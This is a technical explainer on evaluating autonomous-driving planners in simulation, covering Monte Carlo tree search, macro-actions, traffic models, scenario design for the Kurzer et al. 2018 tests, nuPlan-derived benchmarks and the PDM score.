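# Testing autonomous driving planners in simulation: learned sub-behaviours, convergence speed and adversarial traffic

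## What a driving planner does and how it is tested in simulation

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's next manoeuvre, path and speed. In the traditional design, a perception module turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a description of the scene, including the lanes, other road users and their speeds. A prediction module then estimates where those road users will go. The planner uses this information to produce a trajectory, a series of positions with times attached, and the control module converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Newer "end-to-end" systems train these stages together, often as one network, but they still have to produce a plan. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that these systems should be judged by the safety and reliability of that plan.

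Developers test planners in simulated traffic before putting them on the road, partly for safety and partly because safety-critical cases are rare both on the road and in recordings of human driving, as Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *TreeIRL*. In a simulator, testers can repeat the same aggressive cut-in as often as they like and vary one thing at a time. Planners that use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) try out many possible futures before each choice. Tomov and colleagues, who work at the self-driving company Motional, knew of none that had been tested outside simulation before they drove theirs for more than 500 miles around Las Vegas. The earlier MCTS planner in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner, 2018) was evaluated only in simulation.

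### Closed-loop and open-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what it faces next. One example is the nuPlan benchmark, presented in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) and built on 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities. The simulator first places the simulated car under test (the ego vehicle) and the other road users where a real recording had them. It passes the planner the map and the recent motion of everything in the scene, and the planner returns a trajectory. A controller then works out how a real car could follow that trajectory, so a planner cannot score well by proposing impossible motion. Meanwhile, a traffic model moves the other road users. The new positions become the planner's input at the next time step.

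Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, write one turn of this cycle as a pair of equations, which their simulator applies ten times a second:

$$s^{0}_{t+1} = C(\pi(m, x)), \qquad \{s^{i}_{t+1}\}_{i=1}^{N-1} = F(m, x)$$

Here $s^0$ is the state of the ego vehicle and $s^i$ that of each of the other $N-1$ road users, $m$ is the map, and $x$ holds the recent trajectories of all $N$. The planner is $\pi$, the controller $C$ and the traffic model $F$. Both equations take the same $x$, which includes the ego vehicle's latest motion. If the planner brakes late, it must handle a smaller gap a tenth of a second later, and so must the cars around it if $F$ makes them respond to the ego vehicle.

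In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle follows the recording whatever the planner proposes, and the score measures how close the proposed path is to the one the human driver took, typically as an average distance in metres. The test is easy to run and repeat. But a planner can be slightly wrong at every step without its errors accumulating, because the car returns to its recorded position each time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a small error in keeping to the middle of the lane, which in closed loop can build up until the car leaves the road. Open-loop scoring also cannot test a planner's decision to continue overtaking or drop back into the lane, because that decision depends on what the other vehicles do in the meantime, as *NuPlan* (2021), the first description of the benchmark, noted.

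Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same planners in opposite orders. Among the baselines of Karnchanachari and colleagues, UrbanDriver, which learned to imitate human drivers, scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop, while a simple rule-based planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance scored 0.30. In closed loop with traffic that reacts, the rule-based planner led by 0.76 to 0.67. The simulated traffic used much the same car-following rule as this planner, which Karnchanachari and colleagues concede may have helped it. This cannot fully explain its lead, since it also scored higher, by 0.73 to 0.68, when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) had reported the same reversal between learned and rule-based planners.

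Those scores are now out of date, but the causes that Guan and colleagues give for the disagreement do not depend on any one generation of planners. Open-loop tests score a planner in situations a human expert got into, while closed-loop tests score it in situations its own driving leads to. Open-loop scores often penalise a good alternative to what the human did, and the tests usually leave out how other traffic would react. The remaining cause is that closed-loop scores also depend on the controller, the simulator's physics and chance, though they are still better evidence of how well a planner drives.

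Some benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. *NAVSIM* (2024) replaced distance from the human path with a score for safety and progress, computed with traffic that does not react to the planner. It found that this score tracked closed-loop results, which distance measures clearly did not. Guan and colleagues accept such scores as a proxy for closed-loop tests but warn that they still rank some planners differently.

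### States, primitive actions and return

A program that searches for a good plan usually represents the driving task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some *state*, the planner picks an action, and the world moves to a new state and yields a numerical *reward*. In Tomov and colleagues' planner, the state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and of the car ahead, the time elapsed, the speed limit, and the furthest point the ego vehicle may reach, such as a red light.

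A *primitive action* is the smallest choice available to the planner. Kurzer and colleagues allow five: accelerate, decelerate, do nothing, change lane left, and change lane right. Tomov's planner also has five, but they change only speed along the lane. They are values of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from −2 to 2 m/s³.

The reward adds up whatever the designers want from the drive, usually safety, progress and comfort, each with its own weight. What a planner tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards along the drive with later ones discounted:

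$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ the last step the planner considers, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Tomov's planner looks 8 seconds ahead in 16 steps of half a second, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A penalty 16 steps away then counts for about 85 per cent of an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it would count for 19 per cent, and a planner could rationally accept a good deal of trouble 8 seconds ahead for a little comfort now.

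### Monte Carlo tree search

Five actions over 16 steps make $5^{16}$ possible sequences, about 153 billion. A planner that must respond ten times a second cannot try them all. MCTS samples them instead, using the results of earlier samples to decide where to sample next. It stores the results in a tree whose root is the present state, with a branch for each action and a node for each resulting state. Each iteration is one trial from the root to a simulated outcome and back, and has four phases.

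Suppose the ego vehicle is behind a slow lorry and can stay in lane, change to the left lane or brake. The returns lie between 0 and 1, and the search has made 12 iterations so far. In the first phase, *selection*, the search walks down the tree from the root and picks an action at each node. It should favour actions that have done well, but an action that has had only one or two unlucky trials deserves another look. Kocsis and Szepesvári settled this in 2006 with a rule they named UCT. As Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, define it, the search picks the action $a$ that maximises

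$$Q(s,a) + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average return of the trials that took action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ the number of times the search took $a$ there, and $C_p$ a constant that sets the strength of exploration. The second term is a bonus for neglected actions. It shrinks each time the search tries the action and creeps up while the search tries others. With $C_p = 1/\sqrt{2}$ the example might look like this:

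| Action | Trials | Average return | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| Change left | 4 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 1.71 |
| Brake | 2 | 0.30 | 1.58 | 1.88 |

Braking has the worst average but still gets the next trial, because two trials are little evidence. In the second phase, *expansion*, the search reaches a node where it has not yet tried some action, say a lane change after braking, and adds the resulting state to the tree. In the third phase, *simulation*, the program plays the drive forward from the new state to the planning horizon with a quick policy, and adds up the rewards to get the return. This is called a rollout. In the fourth phase, *backpropagation*, the program goes back up the path and uses the return to update the count and the average at every node. If the return is 0.36, the average for braking rises from 0.30 to 0.32 over three trials,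 its bonus falls to 1.31 and its sum to 1.63. Changing left now has the highest sum, 1.73, and gets the fourteenth trial.

When time runs out, the planner chooses the root action with the best average or the most visits. It typically carries out only that first step, then searches again from the car's new position.

The choice of rollout policy can determine whether a planner is fast enough to use. Kurzer and colleagues choose rollout actions at random. Tomov and colleagues compared several policies on a laptop and found that 400 iterations took about 10 milliseconds with a simple car-following rule in the rollouts and about 570 with a neural network. Anything over 100 milliseconds was too slow for their car, which ruled out the network regardless of how well it might drive.

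Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of choosing the wrong action at the root goes to zero as the number of iterations grows, for a single decision-maker with a finite horizon and a suitably scaled bonus. The proof concerns the limit, and a car stops searching long before that. In their experiments on artificial game trees, the number of iterations needed to find the right move grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$, where $B$ is the number of actions per step and $D$ the depth. For five actions and 16 steps, that would be about 390,000. Driving probably needs fewer iterations than such games, since many neighbouring plans are almost equally good. Tomov's planner stopped improving at around 400 iterations, but it only had to control speed. Searching deeply takes a lot of computation once a planner must also change lanes and account for the choices of several other drivers, which is why there is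 interest in larger units of action.

### Macro-actions, and hierarchical against flat search

A human driver does not plan an overtaking manoeuvre as a string of half-second decisions. The formal counterpart of this comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who introduced the term "option" for a course of action that extends over several time steps. They had earlier used "macro-action" for closely related structures, and the driving literature uses both words. An option has three components, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

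- $I$, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- $\pi$, the inner policy, selects the actions while the option runs.
- $\beta$, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

For overtaking, Kurzer and colleagues set the start condition as being behind a slower vehicle with a lane to the left, and the end condition as being ahead of that vehicle. The inner policy is any sequence of lane changes and accelerations that gets the car from one to the other. A primitive action also counts as an option, one that lasts exactly one step, so a planner can freely mix primitive actions with longer options.

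Flat search builds its tree from primitive actions only and makes a choice at every step. Hierarchical search makes choices on two levels. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) describes how, in motorway driving, the upper policy picks a new option only when the last one has ended, while the policy inside the option picks an action at every step. A short burst of acceleration and a slow lane change can then each count as one upper-level decision.

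If a planner has four macro-actions and each lasts four steps, a 16-step plan consists of four choices, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible plans instead of 153 billion. This count applies only if the inner policies are already fixed. However, the best plan may need a way of overtaking that the designer did not think of, and Kurzer and colleagues warn that naive ready-made macro-actions can work worse than planning with primitive actions alone. Their planner therefore receives only the start and end conditions and has to learn the inner policies during the search. This restores the flexibility but also brings back much of the work that the hierarchy was supposed to remove, so only a test can show whether there is still a net gain.

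### The other cars: log replay and the Intelligent Driver Model

Every closed-loop result depends on the traffic model, and two old models remain in wide use. One is log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Their behaviour is human until the ego vehicle does something the original driver did not, after which they may drive into it. Tomov and colleagues, who tested with log replay, mention improbable rear-end collisions when the ego vehicle is only slightly slower than the original car. They kept their simulations to 20 seconds and counted only collisions the ego vehicle could have avoided by slowing down.

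The alternative is a rule that reacts. The most common is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, its desired speed $v_0$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead, and the rate $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap:

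$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable deceleration, $s_0$ the gap kept at a standstill, $T$ the time gap the driver wants to the car in front, and $s^*$ the resulting desired distance. On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. When the gap is too small, the same term dominates and the car brakes. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres behind another, with a desired speed of 30 m/s, $a = 1$ m/s², $b = 2$ m/s², $s_0 = 2$ m and $T = 1.5$ s. If the car ahead is also travelling at 20 m/s, the desired distance is 32 metres and the follower accelerates at about 0.4 m/s². If the car ahead is travelling at only 15 m/s, the desired distance rises to 67 metres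 and the follower brakes at about 1 m/s².

IDM cars do not run into the car in front, at least in the single-lane setting the model was made for, but city traffic is more demanding. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes IDM traffic as predictable, cooperative and uniform, which makes tests artificially easy. Peng and colleagues report nearly the opposite, that IDM cars often behave uncooperatively at junctions. Both can be right, because the formula includes only one other vehicle, the one ahead in the lane. An IDM car reliably gives way to a planner that is already in front of it, but does not respond to one approaching from the side. In 8-second simulations by Peng and colleagues, IDM traffic had the fewest collisions among the other cars (0.17 per cent) but more collisions with the ego vehicle than log replay did (2.33 against 1.53 per cent).

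A "reactive" nuPlan test is only partly reactive, because pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. Recent work has added traffic models learned from human driving. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, tests its planner with log replay, IDM and a retrained version of SMART, a network that predicts the motion of all road users together. Researchers still describe the newer models by comparing them with log replay and IDM.

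### The three goals of the 2018 evaluation

Kurzer and colleagues set three goals for their planner and tested each in a separate simulated scenario. The planner should learn which macro-action to choose and how to carry it out, converge on a good plan in fewer iterations than flat MCTS, and find robust solutions when other drivers do not cooperate.

The test for the third goal, robustness, uses an oncoming car that holds a constant speed and ignores the ego vehicle. This breaks the planner's assumption that other drivers take its interests into account, but the car is only non-cooperative, not adversarial. Adversarial traffic is a harder test because a search or a trained policy picks the other cars' movements to make the planner fail. The 2018 evaluation varied the oncoming car's speed between 5 and 17 m/s but did not search for movements that cause failures, so a planner could pass it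 and still have weaknesses that an adversary would find.

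## Choosing and specifying the scenarios

A scenario can test one of these goals only if a planner that meets the goal drives differently in it from one that does not. *Tactical Cooperative Planning for Autonomous Highway Driving using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lenz, Kessler and Knoll, 2016) gives a good example, built for an earlier tree-search planner. A lane ends beside a line of traffic whose gaps are too small for the car in the ending lane to merge. A planner that ignores how drivers influence each other would expect that car to stop at the end of its lane. Their planner, which controlled a car in the line, slowed down and opened a gap. If the gaps had been wider, the car could have merged without help, and the test would not have measured cooperation.

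### From a traffic conflict to a repeatable test

To repeat a test, other people need to know the road layout, each vehicle's starting position, starting speed, goal and controller, the time limit, and what counts as success. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020) specifies nearly all of this for a busy merge. The road follows a satellite image of a real one. Each car starts on one of three lane segments and heads for one of three exits, both chosen at random. Starting speeds range from 0 to 5 m/s. There are up to ten other cars, and the IDM cars among them have desired speeds of 10 to 20 m/s. The drive ends when the ego vehicle reaches its exit, when its outline overlaps another car's, when its centre is more than three quarters of a lane width from the nearest lane's centre line, or after 1,000 steps of 0.1 seconds.

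The time limit matters because a planner that stops and waits forever never has a collision. Zhou's master's thesis, *Decentralized Planning of Macro-Actions for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2018), which studies nearly the same planner as the 2018 evaluation, defines the success rate as how often the planner resolves the conflict within a given number of steps. Zhou points out that this differs from one minus the collision rate. For example, a car that waits safely behind a parked lorry until time runs out does not count as a success, even though it has not crashed.

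Scenario specifications can easily omit what controls the other vehicles. Lenz and colleagues ran one two-car merge three times, changing only the weight that each driver gives to the other's costs. With a weight of 0, the other car kept its speed and the ego vehicle had to brake hard. At 0.5, the other car sped up a little and the ego vehicle merged behind it. At 1, the other car slowed down and let the ego vehicle merge ahead. Anyone who copied the road and the starting positions but not this weight could get any of the three results.

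Testers also have to decide whether every run starts the same way. A fixed start makes it easier to see why a planner failed, but the planner may pass only because that arrangement suits it. In the merge in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a car on a side road has to join the main road before it reaches an obstacle. The test adds random noise to preset starting positions and speeds, so the two cars may collide unless they adjust considerably. Testers can still repeat such a run if they save the random seeds.

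### The three scenarios of 2018

Kurzer and colleagues describe each vehicle by its starting position, speed and lane, and by its desired speed and lane. The position is measured at the middle of the rear axle. In the overtaking and double merge tests, the planner makes a new choice every 2 seconds.

| Scenario | Vehicle | Start | Starting speed | Wanted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Rear car | 5 m | 15 m/s | 25 m/s |
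| | Middle car | 25 m | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
| | Front car | 45 m | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Double merge | Two moving cars | not given | 25 m/s | 25 m/s |
| | Four parked cars | not given | 0 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | Ego vehicle | 5 m | 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
| | Oncoming car | 195 m | 5–17 m/s | unchanged |
| | Parked car | 100 m | 0 | 0 |

In the overtaking scenario, all three cars start in the rightmost lane, which is also their target lane. Only the front car is already driving at its target speed. The middle car has one slower car to pass, and the rear car has two, including the middle car, which is about to pull out. The rear car must therefore either follow the middle car out or go one lane further left. Because the two overtaking manoeuvres may need different sequences of actions, the scenario suits the first goal, learning macro-actions.

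The scenario also requires the planner to look well ahead. Even if the rear car were already travelling at 25 m/s, it would need 4 seconds to draw level with the front car and another 2 to get 20 metres clear. It also has to accelerate and change lanes, so the first lane change brings a benefit only several steps later. A planner with a short horizon would count the penalty for leaving its preferred lane but little of the benefit. Kurzer and colleagues let the search look up to 20 steps ahead, or 40 seconds.

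In the double merge, two cars drive on a three-lane road where parked cars block both outer lanes. Only the middle lane is free, so the two cars must settle their order before they reach the obstacles. Kurzer and colleagues used this scenario to compare convergence speeds. It suits that purpose because most random sequences of actions end in a crash, which makes good plans hard to find by sampling.

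The difficulty depends heavily on how far away the parked cars are, which the 2018 paper does not state. In Zhou's thesis, both moving cars start at 5 metres and the first parked cars stand at 100 metres, but the starting speed is 15 m/s instead of the paper's 25 m/s. A car covers the 95 metres in 6.3 seconds at 15 m/s, enough time for four choices, and in 3.8 seconds at 25 m/s, enough for two. One braking action in Zhou's settings reduces the speed by 4 m/s over 2 seconds, so a car needs about 56 metres to stop from 15 m/s and about 156 metres from 25 m/s. It can therefore stop before the parked cars in Zhou's version, but could not do so from the published speed over the same distance. Kurzer and colleagues report that flat search often brought the car to a standstill, so their obstacles were presumably further away or their brakes stronger.

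The goals also differ. In the published version, each car's goal is to keep its current lane, which gives it an incentive to move back after passing the obstacle. In the thesis, the goal for both cars is the middle lane, so they can stay there. The thesis also has an overtaking scenario with the same starting positions but desired speeds of 30, 25 and 15 m/s. Anyone who repeats one of these tests should state which version they used.

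They also have to correct two apparent misprints. Zhou's table for the double merge lists the parked cars in the right and middle lanes, but the text puts them in the two outer lanes. The bottleneck table by Kurzer and colleagues starts the oncoming car in the lane that the parked car blocks, so the two would collide if the oncoming car held its speed and course. The thesis puts the oncoming car in the other lane.

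The bottleneck is a narrow road with one lane in each direction. A parked car blocks the ego vehicle's lane, halfway between the ego vehicle and an oncoming car and 95 metres from each. The ego vehicle has to decide whether to pass the obstacle first or wait, and the oncoming driver will not cooperate. The oncoming car's speed ranges from 5 to 17 m/s, which includes cases where each choice is right. It reaches the obstacle in 19 seconds at the lowest speed and 5.6 at the highest. The ego vehicle would take 9.5 seconds at its starting speed, or about 6.8 if it accelerated at 2 m/s² to its desired speed. Ignoring the room it needs to pull out and back in, it arrives first without accelerating if the oncoming car drives slower than 10 m/s, and cannot arrive first if that car drives faster than about 14 m/s. Between those speeds, it has to accelerate early to arrive first, so these are the most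 informative speeds to test.

Zhou tuned the planner's parameters on a free drive, a simple merge, the bottleneck and two versions of overtaking. The double merge is the only one of the three main scenarios not used for tuning. If the 2018 paper kept those parameters, sensible driving in the bottleneck and overtaking scenarios is weaker evidence that the planner would cope with a new situation. This would be a bigger problem if Zhou had looked for the best possible values, rather than ones that made the algorithm work reasonably.

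### The other double merge

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) had already used "double merge" in another sense, for a place where traffic arrives from the left and the right, shares a stretch of road and separates again. Some cars stay on their own side while others cross over. The ego vehicle receives its target side 300 metres before the merge area, which is 100 metres long. At 16 m/s it covers the full 400 metres in 25 seconds, or 250 steps at ten decisions per second.

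Tang uses the term in the same way, as another name for a "zipper merge", and cites the 2016 paper.

| | Parked-car layout (2018) | Crossing layout (2016) | Crossing layout (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Three lanes, outer two blocked | Two streams share 100 m of road | Three entries and three exits |
| Moving cars | Two | Busy traffic, number not fixed | Ego vehicle and up to ten others |
| Starting speed | 25 m/s | About 16 m/s | 0–5 m/s |
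| Goal | Keep own lane and speed | Leave on the assigned side | Reach the assigned exit |
| Failure without a crash | Stuck behind the parked cars | Leaving on the wrong side | Leaving the road or running out of time |

In the 2018 layout, both cars need the same free lane, and the conflict ends once one goes ahead of the other. In the crossing layout, a car moving left may need the gap that a car moving right is about to leave, and several such exchanges can happen at once. The ego vehicle can also miss its exit without colliding with another car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their planner to merge smoothly and without disrupting other traffic, so even a successful merge could earn a low reward.

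Results from the two layouts therefore cannot be pooled. Tang raised the rate of successful merges from 63 to over 98 per cent through self-play, in which earlier copies of the policy drove some of the other cars. We cannot infer from this how often any planner gets two cars past four parked ones. The 2016 work by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also gives no benchmark figures for comparison. They used proprietary software and data, call their experiment a demonstration, and leave a reproducible comparison to later work.

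The word "overtaking" is similarly ambiguous. In the 2018 test, it means passing slower cars on a road with several lanes in the same direction. In interPlan, a later benchmark, it means pulling out around a parked car, usually with traffic coming the other way. This is much closer to the bottleneck scenario in the 2018 test.

### Scenarios from recorded traffic

Hand-built scenarios are easy to vary, but they are few and contain only the conflicts their designer thought of. A planner that passes all three 2018 scenarios may still fail at a roundabout. One remedy is to take the starting states from recordings of real traffic, which supply road layouts and combinations of vehicles that nobody would have drawn by hand.

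The most widely used set of this kind is Val14, which contains 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* introduced it as a stand-in for nuPlan's online leaderboard and obtained almost identical scores on the two. Val14 covers 14 of nuPlan's more than 70 scenario types, with up to 100 scenarios of each, although some types had fewer available.

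A set like this contains mostly everyday driving, in which drivers stay in their lane and avoid the car in front. In 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues tested the Predictive Driver Model (PDM), a rule-based planner that won the nuPlan competition in 2023. PDM assumes that all other road users will keep their present velocity for the next 4 seconds. It then generates 15 IDM drives along its lane, each with a different target speed, scores them for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and executes the best. PDM cannot change lanes, yet it scores 92.13 out of 100 on Val14, well ahead of several learned planners, including DiffusionPlanner at 82.80. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that lane following with collision checks largely solves the benchmark, so a high score on it is little evidence that a planner can negotiate.

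The same planner scores 41.68 on interPlan, which *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced. This benchmark takes recorded nuPlan scenes and adds difficulties by hand, such as construction zones, accidents, pedestrians stepping into the road and parked cars in the way. It has 80 scenarios in eight categories. The separate parts of PDM's score explain most of the fall:

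| Part of PDM's score | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 97.90 | 91.25 |
| Comfort | 94.72 | 93.75 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 99.46 | 100 |
| Progress along the route | 90.26 | 44.91 |
| Overall | 92.13 | 41.68 |

PDM remains fairly safe and comfortable on interPlan, but it gets only half as far as on Val14. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* had already reported scores of 92 on Val14 and 42 on interPlan for this planner. In that paper's tests, PDM stops in front of accidents and scores zero there, as does almost every other planner in the comparison. It completes only the easiest of the ten overtaking scenarios, which has no oncoming traffic. Val14 rarely includes such obstacles, so a planner that cannot get around them rarely loses points for it.

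This is strong evidence that Val14 is too easy to distinguish good planners from merely careful ones, but weaker evidence about which planner is better at interaction. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested a policy they had trained by self-play using PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. It scored only 67.24 on Val14 but 42.10 on interPlan, slightly above PDM. Because interPlan has 80 scenarios, a single one can move the average by 1.25 points, which is more than the policy's 0.42-point lead. interPlan also covers only a few maps, and its traffic still follows IDM, with parameters changed to make some drivers more cautious or more assertive.

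### Selecting scenarios for difficulty

A tester can also search the recordings for hard cases, but must then define "hard". For each scenario type in nuPlan, Test14-Hard takes the 20 scenarios on which PDM does worst. Distelzweig and colleagues object that this ties the benchmark to one planner's weaknesses. A planner with different weaknesses gets an easier test, and PDM is bound to look worse than it would on hard cases chosen another way.

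Their own set, Interactive1k, uses a score computed from the recording alone. They applied it to the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded urban driving, and kept the 1,000 scenarios with the highest interactivity score:

$$S_{\text{int}} = \lambda_{\text{lane}} \sum_i w_i \min\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i}, 1\right)$$

Each $c_i$ measures one kind of difficulty, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\tau_i$ is the value above which increases in $c_i$ no longer count. The factor $\lambda_{\text{lane}}$ is 1 if reaching the goal requires a lane change or a turn and 0.5 otherwise.

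| Component | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's | 0.30 | 4 |
| Steps with under 3 seconds to a collision at present speeds | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in acceleration near other road users | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in steering near other road users | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 m at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 m |

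Suppose that two other paths cross the ego vehicle's, adding 0.15 to the score. The vehicle spends 15 steps within 3 seconds of a collision, adding 0.05, and its acceleration and steering changes each reach half their threshold, adding 0.075 each. The 12 nearby road users add 0.10, since the two above the threshold of ten don't count, and the goal 80 metres away adds 0.08. The total is 0.53. If the ego vehicle only had to drive straight on, the score would be halved to 0.265. No straight drive can score more than 0.5, however crowded the road is.

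To show the effect of this selection, Distelzweig and colleagues also drew a set of 1,000 random scenarios, Random1k, from the same data. In IDM traffic, PDM scores 63.91 on the random set and 24.11 on the interactive one. These scores are not comparable with the 92.13 on Val14 because they use a different formula from nuPlan's. PDM's lack of a lane-change action may account for part of the gap between the two sets, since the selection favours scenarios that need a lane change or a turn. A low score on the interactive set can therefore reflect a missing action as well as poor reasoning about other drivers.

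The score also depends on what the human driver did in the recording. A driver who sees trouble early and eases off produces few sharp changes in acceleration and few near-collisions, so a scene that demands foresight may rank low. Distelzweig and colleagues have not yet included traffic lights and stop signs, which often determine who has priority in a city. The selection is at least explicit, so another tester can change a weight and see which scenarios drop out.

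Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench4Merge*, gave up variety to cover one conflict thoroughly. They extracted more than 50,000 starting states from recordings of dense traffic, in which cars creep along a few metres apart, and sorted them into three density classes by average speed and spacing. The ego vehicle has to merge from a side lane. In one published example, it must merge between the 100-metre and 120-metre marks, while the traffic beside it moves at 2.71 m/s. Covering those 20 metres at that speed takes about 7 seconds, not much longer than the 6 seconds that the much faster cars in the 2016 double merge spend in their merge area. Networks trained on recordings drive the cars in the main lane, and some yield less readily than others to a merging car.

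One planner trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 85 per cent of its merges in an earlier environment with IDM traffic. In Bench4Merge it managed 55 per cent in the densest class, 35 in the middle one and 50 in the least dense. The middle class was the hardest, so density is evidently a poor measure of difficulty, at least for this planner. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall from 85 per cent to the more realistic behaviour of the other drivers. But the starting states also changed, and separating the two causes would take a further run with IDM drivers in the recorded starting states.

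## Scoring a simulated drive

A success rate counts a smooth merge the same as one that made another driver brake hard. Most benchmarks therefore measure several things about each drive and combine them into one score. But two studies from autumn 2026 found that widely used scores can stay level or rise while the driving gets worse.

### The usual measures

The most important measure is the at-fault collision. A simulator registers a collision when the ego vehicle's outline, seen from above, overlaps that of something else. It then applies fixed rules to assign fault. In nuPlan, as described by Karnchanachari and colleagues, the ego vehicle is at fault if it hits something stopped, something ahead of it or, while changing lanes, a vehicle in the next lane. It is not at fault if another car hits it from behind or while it is standing still.

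Log replay needs such rules, but they also mean that a planner isn't penalised for braking for no reason and causing a rear-end crash. Traffic behind the car therefore hardly affects the score, and *NAVSIM* suggests that this may be why a planner with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100 on its benchmark, against 84.0 for the best planners with lidar or all-round cameras. The rules also vary between benchmarks. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of unusual road situations, counts a sideways contact against the ego vehicle only if it is off the road or straddling lanes, so its collision rates are not directly comparable with nuPlan's.

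A simulated drive fails the off-road check if any corner of the ego vehicle's outline leaves the mapped drivable area at any moment.

Time to collision detects near misses. It is the time until the ego vehicle and another road user would touch if both kept their current speed and heading. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The drive fails the check if the value ever drops below a set limit.

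Progress is the distance covered along the route, divided by a reference distance. In nuPlan the reference is how far the human driver got. *NAVSIM* uses an estimate of how far a rule-based planner could safely have gone. The human drivers average only 87.5 per cent of that, so a planner that copied them perfectly would not get full marks.

Comfort checks compare acceleration, jerk and turning rates with limits taken from human driving, and one breach fails the whole drive. Rule compliance usually covers the speed limit and the direction of travel. In nuPlan, driving more than 2 metres into oncoming traffic halves the score, and more than 6 metres reduces it to zero.

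### The PDM score

*NAVSIM* combines five of these measures into the PDM score. The name comes from the Predictive Driver Model, which uses the same formula to choose among its candidate drives. Each component lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PDMS} = s_{\text{col}} \cdot s_{\text{road}} \cdot \frac{5\,s_{\text{prog}} + 5\,s_{\text{ttc}} + 2\,s_{\text{comf}}}{12}$$

The collision component $s_{\text{col}}$ is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. The road component $s_{\text{road}}$ is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise. Progress $s_{\text{prog}}$ can take any value from 0 to 1, while time to collision $s_{\text{ttc}}$ and comfort $s_{\text{comf}}$ are pass or fail.

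Suppose the ego vehicle drives around a parked lorry. It hits nothing, stays on the road, keeps a safe distance, rides smoothly and covers 80 per cent of the reference distance. The weighted average is (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.92. Both safety components are 1, so multiplying by them gives a score of 0.92. Now suppose the drive is the same except that one rear wheel cuts across the verge on the way back into the lane. Then $s_{\text{road}}$ is 0, so the score is 0. The table shows three other variations.

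| Drive | Collision | Road | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Leaves the road | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brakes harshly once | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Comes too close once | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Never moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

Multiplication stops a planner from making up for unsafe driving with good progress. If the road check were a term in the average with a weight of 5, the drive across the verge would still score 11/17, or 0.65.

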